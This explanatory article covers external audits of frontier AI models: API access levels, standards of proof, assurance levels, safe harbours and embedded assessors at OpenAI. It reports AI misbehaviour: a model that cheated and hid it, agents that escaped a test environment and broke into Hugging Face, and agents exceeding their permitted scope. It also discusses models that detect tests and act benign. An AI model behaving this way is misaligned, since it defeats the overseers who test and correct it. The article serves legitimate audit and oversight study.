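# External auditing of frontier AI models through restricted API access

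## What an outside auditor can reach

An external audit of a frontier AI model is an examination of the model, or of its developer's claims about it, by a party outside the company that trained it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, neural networks that learn from very large bodies of text and then generate text, computer code or commands for other software. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini series as examples. Developers of frontier models keep the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, on servers under their own control. Most outside auditors, like customers, have to reach the model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets outside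 software send the model inputs and receive its outputs.

Hurel and colleagues also distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which combines that network with an interface, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. Developers often make claims about a model, but an outsider with an API account can only query a system that contains it.

### What an API call sends and returns

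Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the API reference page for its Claude models, lists what a caller sends and receives. The caller names a model and sends the conversation so far, and can add a system prompt (standing instructions that give the model a role, a goal or limits), descriptions of tools the model may use, a setting for the reasoning text the model generates before it answers, and a maximum length. The response contains the model's output, the name of the model, the reason it stopped, and a count of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Each call is normally independent, so the caller's software resends the whole conversation every time.

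Tools turn a language model into an agent, which carries out a task over many steps. Suppose an auditor offers a model a tool for deleting files. The model cannot delete anything by itself. It returns a request to use the tool, with the name of the file. The auditor's software then deletes the file, or pretends to, and sends back the result, after which the model makes its next request or ends its turn. A single test run may take dozens of calls, so agent tests cost far more than questions and answers. In exchange, the auditor sees every action that the model attempts with these tools, because the auditor's own software executes them. (The developer's servers run some other tools, such as web search.)

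The system prompt is one of several layers that complicate what the auditor observes. An auditor using the API writes their own, but the developer's products may use a different one that the public never sees, and a model that behaves well under the auditor's prompt may behave differently under the developer's. Knowing the deployed prompt also helps the auditor interpret a refusal, which can reflect either an instruction or a lack of ability.

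Safety filters are a second layer: separate programs, often called classifiers, that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the filters apart from the rest of the system. A harmless result may therefore come from either the model or the filter. Anthropic's API also lets callers opt in to a fallback, in which a substitute model takes over when the requested one declines for policy reasons. An auditor who switches this on may record the behavior of two models under one name.

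Many models generate reasoning text, or chain of thought, before their answer. This text can help an auditor tell whether a model was unable to do a task or declined to. Developers choose whether API users see it in full, in summary or not at all.

Finally, the developer controls who can use its models and how much. Anthropic's API rejects calls from an organisation that has crossed its monthly usage threshold or whose usage is growing too fast, and the company can disable an account on trust and safety grounds. It offers some models, including its Mythos models for cybersecurity and biology research, only through verification or trusted access programmes. Auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour have some reason to worry about these controls.

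### Four kinds of access

Researchers classify audits by how much of the model and its history the auditor can examine. Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for material about the model. The example questions below are all about an agent that is allowed to work in only one folder.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
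|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's inputs and outputs only | In how many of 500 runs did the model try to delete a file outside its folder? |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as the probabilities of output tokens | In a run where the model asked for permission first, how much probability did it give to the delete command instead? |
| White-box | The weights and internal activations (the values the network computes as it processes an input), with freedom to train the model further | Do the activations suggest that the model is treating the task as a test? |
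| Outside-the-box | Material about the model, such as training data, logs, documents and staff | How many such deletions did the developer's own monitoring record last month? |

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access form a scale, each including what the one before it offers. Outside-the-box access, such as access to the developer's incident log, is separate from that scale. An auditor could have a complete copy of the weights without knowing how many incidents the developer has logged, or have the log without being able to run the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. This is meant to address developers' fear of theft.

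Authors define the access categories differently. Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat them as outside-the-box. Authors also disagree about where to place fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen data. Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box and de facto white-box access, but more recent work classifies fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. An audit's access label is therefore less informative than a list of what the auditor received.

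Different tests need different levels of access. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) classify red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as requiring only queries, and testing whether a model leaks its training data as requiring grey-box access. The white-box question in the table matters because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, warns that a model with this ability and a capacity for deception could appear benign in tests and act differently once in use.

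*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because queries yield concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, which documents alone do not. It also calls the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for frontier models, because it holds only if the developer gives the auditor the same model it gives everyone else and the model behaves the same way when it detects a test.

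### Three aspects of access and three levels

An auditor needs information about the model and time to evaluate it, as well as sufficiently deep access to the model itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as aspects of access.

Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access. Model information covers training data, the configuration in which the developer deploys the model, the developer's internal evaluations, and its safety measures. The developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For internal evaluations, the least it can disclose is a bare assertion about the results, as when OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The most it can disclose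 is the full internal reports with transcripts. Time is the period that evaluators get before release. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, since they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

More of one aspect of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which saves time. But the paper does not treat the aspects as interchangeable. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset.

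Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3, from these aspects. They match each level to a standard in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign. According to the European Commission, the Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
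| AL1 | Black-box, including versions from different points in training, a version without harmlessness training, the chain of thought, and filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt; topics in the training data; assertions about internal tests; design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities and filter responses | AL1 plus tool configurations, sampling settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
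| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the output) and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" processes |

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and they say that the Code allows others. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires "adequate" access for evaluation teams, "including, as appropriate," access to activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues place that kind of access at AL3, beyond the state of the art. A regulator could plausibly read the clause as requiring more than AL1 in ordinary cases. The same appendix gives the 20 business days as an example of a period suitable for most risks and methods.

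According to the paper, which appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work temporarily inside a developer under agreed terms. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, those at OpenAI can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

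An ordinary API account gives less access than AL1. Both are black-box, but an AL1 evaluator can turn off the filters, read the chain of thought and query a version of the model without harmlessness training, all before release. An ordinary account holder gets the commercial product with its safeguards on, and so belongs in the category that Charnock and colleagues call "no external access before deployment". They warn that at this level of access, safeguards can hide what a model is capable of, and rate limits can keep the number of tests too low for statistically significant results.

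### Who audits, and by whose leave

Specialist non-profits do much of the best-known work. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Commercial evaluators include Irregular, which tests cybersecurity capabilities, and the consultancy Accenture, which works with Anthropic according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Among government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Academics, journalists and campaign groups also audit models, usually with less money and no special access.

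External audits can be invited or uninvited. In an invited audit, the developer agrees to the work and sets or negotiates its terms. The auditor may get early access, internal information and technical help, but the developer may keep a good deal of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Google DeepMind paid its external evaluators, collected their raw data and analyses, and had internal experts rate the severity of the harms and write the reports. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

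Even a government auditor cannot count on getting access to a new model before its release. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this. The institute's director confirmed, however, that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. Academics face a milder version of this problem. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers decide who can join their research programmes and can favour work that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat.

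An uninvited auditor opens an account, pays the listed price and, after release, tests the product that customers use. No one has to select the auditor or approve the research question. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on civil society's part in EU audits, concludes that third-party audits with only black-box access have produced insights and can build pressure for deeper access. However, most of the systems in those audits were simpler than today's agents, and the paper credits the results to combining queries with study of the setting in which people used each system.

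### An auditor with 3,000 test runs

A hypothetical developer claims that its model exceeds its authorised scope in fewer than 1 in 1,000 agent tasks. The model exceeds its scope when it does something the instructions did not permit, such as opening an account or altering a file unrelated to the task. An uninvited auditor with an ordinary API account wants to check the claim and can afford 3,000 test runs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the auditor would expect about three violations.

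The auditor can choose the tasks, write the instructions that define the permitted scope, supply simulated tools and record every action the model attempts with them. This puts the auditor in a fairly strong position to support claims about the model's conduct, since the record will include any forbidden action, whatever the reasoning behind it. The auditor also doesn't have to finish before a release date, though the developer can retire the model during the audit. Anthropic, for example, has announced that it will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027.

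The developer has not published the tasks behind its figure, its rule for counting a violation, or its logs of what the model does for paying customers, so the auditor's 3,000 tasks may differ from the developer's in ways that change the rate. The auditor cannot inspect activations for signs that the model recognised a test, and probably cannot see token probabilities, although some developers have offered these through their APIs. The auditor also cannot switch off the filters, which matters because the developer's claim was about the model itself. If a filter stops a run halfway, the auditor cannot tell whether the model would have gone on to exceed its scope.

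## Deciding what to prove and to what standard

The hypothetical developer's claim of fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 agent tasks is about a rate. Auditors also encounter claims about what a model can do, what it never does, what its developer knew or intended, and whether the developer complied with a rule. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and an API account provides enough evidence for only some of them. The auditor also has to choose a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before they report a finding as established.

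### Types of claim

The examples below again concern an agent that has permission to work in only one folder.

| Type of claim | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | The agent can delete a file outside its folder | One verified transcript |
| The model does X at a given rate | The agent does so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | A large enough sample of runs, on tasks like those the claim covers |
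| The model never does X | The agent never does so | No number of transcripts, though one verified deletion would refute it |
| The developer knew or intended X | The developer knew of such deletions before release | Internal documents, logs or testimony from staff |
| The developer complied with a rule | The developer tested for such deletions, as its safety policy requires | An agreed reading of the rule, and evidence about the conduct it governs |

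One transcript can prove that a model has a capability, because the claim is only that the thing is possible. The auditor must still show that the transcript is complete, that it came from the named model and that the tools did what it records. It is much harder to show that a model cannot do something. A failure may reflect a safety filter or weak elicitation, meaning that the auditor's prompting, tools or effort did not bring out what the model can do, and a better-equipped auditor might later succeed.

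Transcripts can't prove that a model never does X, because they cover only the inputs someone has sent, not every input someone might send. Suppose an agent deletes a forbidden file in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. An auditor who ran 3,000 tasks would have about a 74% chance of seeing no deletions. More runs lower the deletion rate that could go unnoticed, but never to zero. Proof would have to come from the system's design, such as software that gives the agent no means of deleting files.

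Transcripts record only what the model did, so an auditor needs other evidence to show what the developer knew or intended. Human rights investigators have the same difficulty. The UN commission on Libya, for example, found that attacks on humanitarian units had taken place but could not establish whether they were intentional, according to a handbook for commissions of inquiry from HPCR (2015), a Harvard research programme on humanitarian policy and conflict. An outside auditor can at least create evidence of later knowledge by sending the developer the transcripts and keeping proof of the date. If the behaviour continues for months afterwards, the developer cannot say it was not told.

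Whether an auditor can check compliance by querying the model depends on the rule. This is often possible for a rule about outcomes, such as a limit on how often a model leaks personal data. A rule about process, such as a duty to assess risks before release, concerns what the developer's staff did, and the evidence for that is mostly inside the company.

### Turning a norm into a measurable claim

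Legal and human rights norms rarely set numerical thresholds. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) proposes a three-step procedure for turning a right into something an evaluator can measure. The procedure is adapted from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which describe how companies should assess and address their effects on people's rights. First, the evaluator picks a real use of the model and a task within it that could harm a right. Second, the evaluator defines the harmful output and designs metrics for it. Third, the evaluator interprets the results by considering how severe the harm is (scale), whom it affects (scope), how likely it is, and whether anyone can put it right (remediability).

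Their case study is headline writing in political news, which bears on the right of access to information. During a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. Raman and colleagues collected articles about the claim from 14 news outlets and had five language models write headlines for them, using 12 versions of the prompt. They sorted the headlines into those that stated the claim was false, those that discredited it indirectly, and those that repeated or implied it without correction. Overall, 18.5% of headlines failed to correct the claim. The failure rate ranged from 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick.

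Raman and colleagues make clear that these percentages measure the models' behavior and do not yet establish an effect on rights. To assess that effect, they rated the risk to access to information as medium in scale, medium in likelihood and high in scope, because the uncorrected headlines often named the group under attack. They thought remedies would be limited, since many people see a headline on social media and never see the correction.

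The last step leaves a lot to judgement. The paper rates the likelihood of harm as medium for access to information, where 18.5% of headlines failed, but as high for freedom of thought, where the models significantly amplified a headline's partisan lean in only 3% of cases. The models also mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did, which may explain the higher rating, but another evaluator could reasonably reverse the two ratings. The counts are also imperfect, because the keyword method that labelled the full set of headlines agreed with human labels only about 79% of the time. Labelling errors may therefore account for some of the gap between the best and worst models. Still, the procedure separates measurement from judgement, so a critic can dispute the rating without disputing the count.

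An auditor could apply the same steps to the agent. If the norm is the right to privacy, the auditor might set tasks on a simulated computer that holds other people's files and count the runs in which the agent opens one without permission. For the rights analysis, the auditor would then consider how sensitive the files were, whose they were, and whether anyone could undo the disclosure.

### Presumption and burden of proof

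Once the claim is measurable, the auditor needs a rule for deciding whether the evidence supports it. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether data are strong enough to reject a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis. They argue that the null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption, such as the presumption of innocence, and that the evidence needed to reject it corresponds to the burden of proof.

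In their notation, *f* is the AI system, which turns each input into a probability distribution over outputs. The requirement, *g*, assigns the system a number, and the system complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For the developer's claim, *g*(*f*) would be the true violation rate minus 0.001. The auditor has to decide whether *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 from the available evidence, which in a black-box audit is *N* inputs with the system's outputs.

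The notation also covers claims that a model never does something. For these claims, *g*(*f*) is the worst harm that any input in a given set produces, minus the most harm the rule allows. A random sample gives a good estimate of an average rate, but it may miss the input that produces the worst harm.

The auditor can start from either of two presumptions:

- **Presumption of compliance.** The null hypothesis is *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, and the alternative is *g*(*f*) > 0. The burden is on the auditor to show a breach.
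- **Presumption of non-compliance.** The null hypothesis is *g*(*f*) > 0, and the alternative is *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. The burden is on the developer to show that the system complies.

A developer will disclose more if the auditor presumes non-compliance, because the developer then has to produce evidence to avoid an adverse result. If the auditor presumes compliance, missing evidence helps the developer, who has no reason to volunteer any.

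The auditor also sets a tolerance, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting the presumption when it is true. With a 5% tolerance and 3,000 runs, the auditor would reject the presumption that the agent complies if there were at least seven violations, and would reject the presumption that it does not comply only if there were none. With one to six violations, the auditor would keep whichever presumption the audit started with.

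These figures depend on the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim, which Cen and Alur call the model. The main assumption here is that the auditor's tasks resemble the ones the developer had in mind. The figures also apply to only one test. An auditor who checks 20 requirements at a 5% tolerance could expect about one false alarm if the system only just meets all of them.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a rule does not specify the presumption. The law passed in 2021 and took effect in 2023. It bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, normally using historical data from the tool's use. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not name a null hypothesis.

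A test can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. Cen and Alur point out that if the null hypothesis is that the tool is unbiased, an audit therefore cannot produce a significant result in the tool's favour, even if the tool is unbiased. Employers would also do best to hand over as little data as they can. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is biased, employers have a reason to supply enough data to show otherwise.

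Cen and Alur have the auditor report compliance unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, just as a court acquits when it lacks proof of guilt. The weakness of this legal analogy is that a report of compliance would mislead after a small test. A model that breaks the rule in 1% of tasks, ten times the developer's figure, would have about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation. It would be more accurate for the auditor to report that it could not show a breach than to report that the model complies.

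The same framework helps to decide how much access an audit needs beyond black-box access, which Cen and Alur defend as the minimum. Their main reason is that models trained with the same data, training procedure or network design can behave very differently, so none of these shows how the released model behaves. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same queries on different developers' models.

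The hypothesis determines whether the auditor needs more than queries. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more under Local Law 144, because the law concerns selection rates, which an auditor can estimate by running a suitable set of applicants through the tool. They accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which much of US law takes into account.

### Standards of proof in courts and human rights inquiries

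A tolerance of 5% controls one kind of error in one test. Legal standards of proof apply to the evidence as a whole, including whether to trust it. HPCR describes the standards that human rights inquiries commonly use. Reasonable suspicion requires a reliable body of material, consistent with other verified circumstances, that tends to show that an event happened. Reasonable grounds to believe requires information that would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe that the event happened. The balance of probabilities requires a fact to be more likely true than not, and is also the usual standard in civil courts in common-law countries. Many criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

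UN inquiries have settled on reasonable grounds as their standard of proof. In *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions*, Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues (2020) found this standard in every UN report they studied, all published from 2015 onwards. The reports on Palestine, South Sudan and Burundi describe it as a "consistent practice". Ali and colleagues explain that inquiries use this standard because they have narrow mandates, little time and no powers of enforcement, so they cannot examine evidence as thoroughly as a court. The standard still requires corroboration, and second-hand information alone cannot meet it.

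According to *The Accountability Turn in Third Wave Human Rights Fact-Finding*, a fact-finding body's standard of proof also depends on its mandate and on how others will use its findings. The UN commission on Timor-Leste, for example, chose reasonable suspicion because it was identifying possible suspects for prosecutors to investigate, and it left judgements of guilt to the courts.

Critics can object that a standard of proof below a criminal court's is unfair to the accused. An inquiry's report can ruin a person's reputation without a trial, on evidence that, in one definition HPCR quotes, "need not be overly convincing or conclusive". Inquiries partly meet this objection by not publishing the names of alleged perpetrators, although their mandates often ask them to identify those responsible.

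The standard is also vague. HPCR reports that investigators tend to use different standards interchangeably, so one inquiry's "reasonable grounds" may be indistinguishable from another's "balance of probabilities". In theory, reasonable grounds is the weaker standard, since a prudent person could have reasonable grounds to believe either of two conflicting accounts.

Like a UN inquiry, an uninvited auditor of an AI model has limited time and no power to compel cooperation. The objection about fairness has less force here, at least for findings about the model's behaviour, because a developer who disputes such a finding can rerun the tests with better access than the auditor had. A person accused of an atrocity has no equivalent option. The objection about vagueness still applies in full, so an auditor who uses the "reasonable grounds" standard should define it in the report.

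### Levels of assurance

Accountants grade their conclusions by how much assurance they give. A review of a company's accounts gives limited assurance, and the accountant reports only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the auditor states an opinion that the accounts are fair.

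Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, build on this practice in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical access and duration | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with token probabilities and removable filters; some internal information; weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
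| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews; months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything; years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
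| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams; continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

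A standard of proof describes how convincing the evidence must be, whereas an AAL mainly describes how much the auditor took on trust from the developer, and therefore which mistakes or deceptions could have gone unnoticed. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements at face value. In the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for this level, the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Accountants use the same negative wording for limited assurance.

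An ordinary API account does not meet even AAL-1. This mainly weakens reassuring findings, because they depend on the developer having hidden nothing. An outsider with very little access can still prove that a model is capable of misbehaving. For example, a verified transcript of an agent deleting a forbidden file relies on almost none of the developer's claims.

### Six violations in 3,000 runs

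Suppose the auditor completes the 3,000 runs and verifies six violations, twice the number expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Under the balance-of-probabilities standard, the auditor asks whether the true rate is more likely to be above the developer's figure than below it. Six violations are about three times as likely if the true rate is 2 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 1,000. An auditor with no prior reason to favour either answer could therefore conclude that the developer's figure is probably wrong, at least for tasks like these. To find "reasonable grounds", as UN inquiries use the term, the auditor would also need support from a separate source, such as a customer's record of a similar incident.

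The same evidence does not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the rate is too high. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, about 8% of audits like this one would produce six or more violations by chance. Bad luck is therefore a plausible explanation, although the 8% is not the probability that the developer is right. The developer could also reply that the auditor's tasks were harder than its own.

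The six transcripts may nevertheless prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model can exceed its authorised scope, because one transcript would have been enough. The auditor can report that finding as established and the finding about the rate as probable. It is best to set the standard for each finding before the first run, since an auditor who has already seen six violations will be tempted to choose a standard that six violations meet.

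## Getting access and agreeing its terms

The auditor with 3,000 test runs already has an account, but before the first run must decide whether to continue as an ordinary customer or ask the developer for deeper access. With deeper access, the auditor can see more, but in return the developer usually gains some control over the questions, the timetable and the people involved.

| Route | What the auditor sees | Who can end it | Cost to independence |
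|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer account | The commercial product, with its safeguards on | The developer, by suspending the account | Little, though fear of suspension may narrow the tests |
| Researcher access programme | Much the same, sometimes before release | The developer, by withdrawing the access | The developer picks the researchers |
| Contracted testing before release | Unreleased models and some internal information | Usually the developer, which sets the release date | Confidentiality duties and an agreed scope |
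| Embedded assessment | Selected internal models, records, documents and staff | In practice the developer, which controls the building and the devices | The developer approves assessors and decides what they can reach |

### Ordinary accounts and safe harbours

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's usage terms. Developers have reasons to restrict what customers do. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that people have used API access alone to extract training data, train rival models on a frontier model's outputs, and jailbreak models (get around their safeguards). But an auditor who tries to make an agent break its rules sends much the same messages as an attacker would, and a developer's automated monitoring may not be able to tell them apart.

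A developer can suspend a researcher's account or threaten legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of both was discouraging good-faith safety research, and asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because someone safe from a lawsuit can still lose an account halfway through a study.

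At a workshop held in October 2024 by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, many speakers wanted more legal and technical protection for outside evaluators, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that software security testing, his former field, had rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, but that AI had none. A flaw in a model's API, for example, also affects every company that has built a product on that API, and it is unclear which of them the researcher should tell. A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

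One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. A developer could ask universities or non-profits to vet applicants, but then someone would again be choosing who may audit. It could instead protect anyone who behaves responsibly, for instance by harming no one and reporting what they find, but it often wouldn't know whether they had until after the tests.

The auditor planning 3,000 runs is less likely to be suspended than most red-teamers, because the agent will get ordinary tasks with simulated tools and no jailbreaks. The auditor would still be wise to save a dated copy of the usage terms, because developers revise them. If the developer suspends the account after 1,200 runs, the auditor should report the suspension along with the results. A suspension is more likely after runs that look alarming, so the sample may not have stopped at a random point.

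### Researcher programmes

Some developers invite outsiders to apply for better access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, from December 2024, invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next frontier models before release. Researchers accepted onto such a programme can also get something close to a private safe harbour if the developer agrees in writing to the kind of testing they plan.

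The drawback, as Mozilla found, is that the developer chooses which applicants to accept. The developer also learns from the application what the auditor intends to test. If the developer refuses, the auditor can go back to an ordinary account, but the tests will no longer be a surprise.

### Contracted testing before release

OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its release) since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed areas including offensive hacking, deception and the model's ability to work alone on long tasks. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods.

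Other contracts are much narrower. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its staff fine-tuned the model to see whether a malicious actor could make it dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the method behind these experiments and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI decided which kinds of recommendation were in scope, and a non-disclosure agreement required METR to get the company's approval for its public post.

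Contracted evaluators may also learn things that no customer could. When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents of the model misbehaving. METR concluded from these incidents and its own observations that the model tended to cheat and to conceal its misbehaviour. It still found the disclosures reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably also catch something worse. That inference is reasonable if OpenAI shared a fair selection of incidents, but an evaluator cannot check this by querying the model.

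Evaluators often have little time to test a model. NPR reports that SecureBio, which evaluates biological risk, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and then received four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

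### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of what they call the only external investigation of the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. According to the magazine Mother Jones, two of the three came from METR and one from another non-profit, and OpenAI initially gave them only two days on site, then invited them back twice.

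Unlike an auditor with an API account, these investigators could study internal evidence of what the agents had done but could not rerun the main model to test an explanation of the agents' behavior.

The investigators had so much material to analyse in a short visit that they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which their report describes as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Findings that a human traced to a particular log entry therefore deserve more confidence than findings that depend on an agent's summary. The report also addresses a list of seven questions, and readers cannot assume that nothing was wrong in areas outside that list.

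### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors usually stay longer and see more. In a version of this arrangement, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, 2026, to review the system that monitors the company's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Developers have a commercial reason for such precautions because they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

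On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a commitment by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named the first four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
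| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

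The assessors will see far more than a customer can. Transluce's staff will read raw chains of thought, query at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and review many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and examine relevant code, data and training results.

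OpenAI controls the limits of this access. It must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the executives but is part of OpenAI's governance.

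The rules on conversations are also strict. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI selects them. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with a safety concern may not want the company to know about the conversation, so this rule could deprive Apollo of some of its most useful leads.

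### The dispute over "employee-like access"

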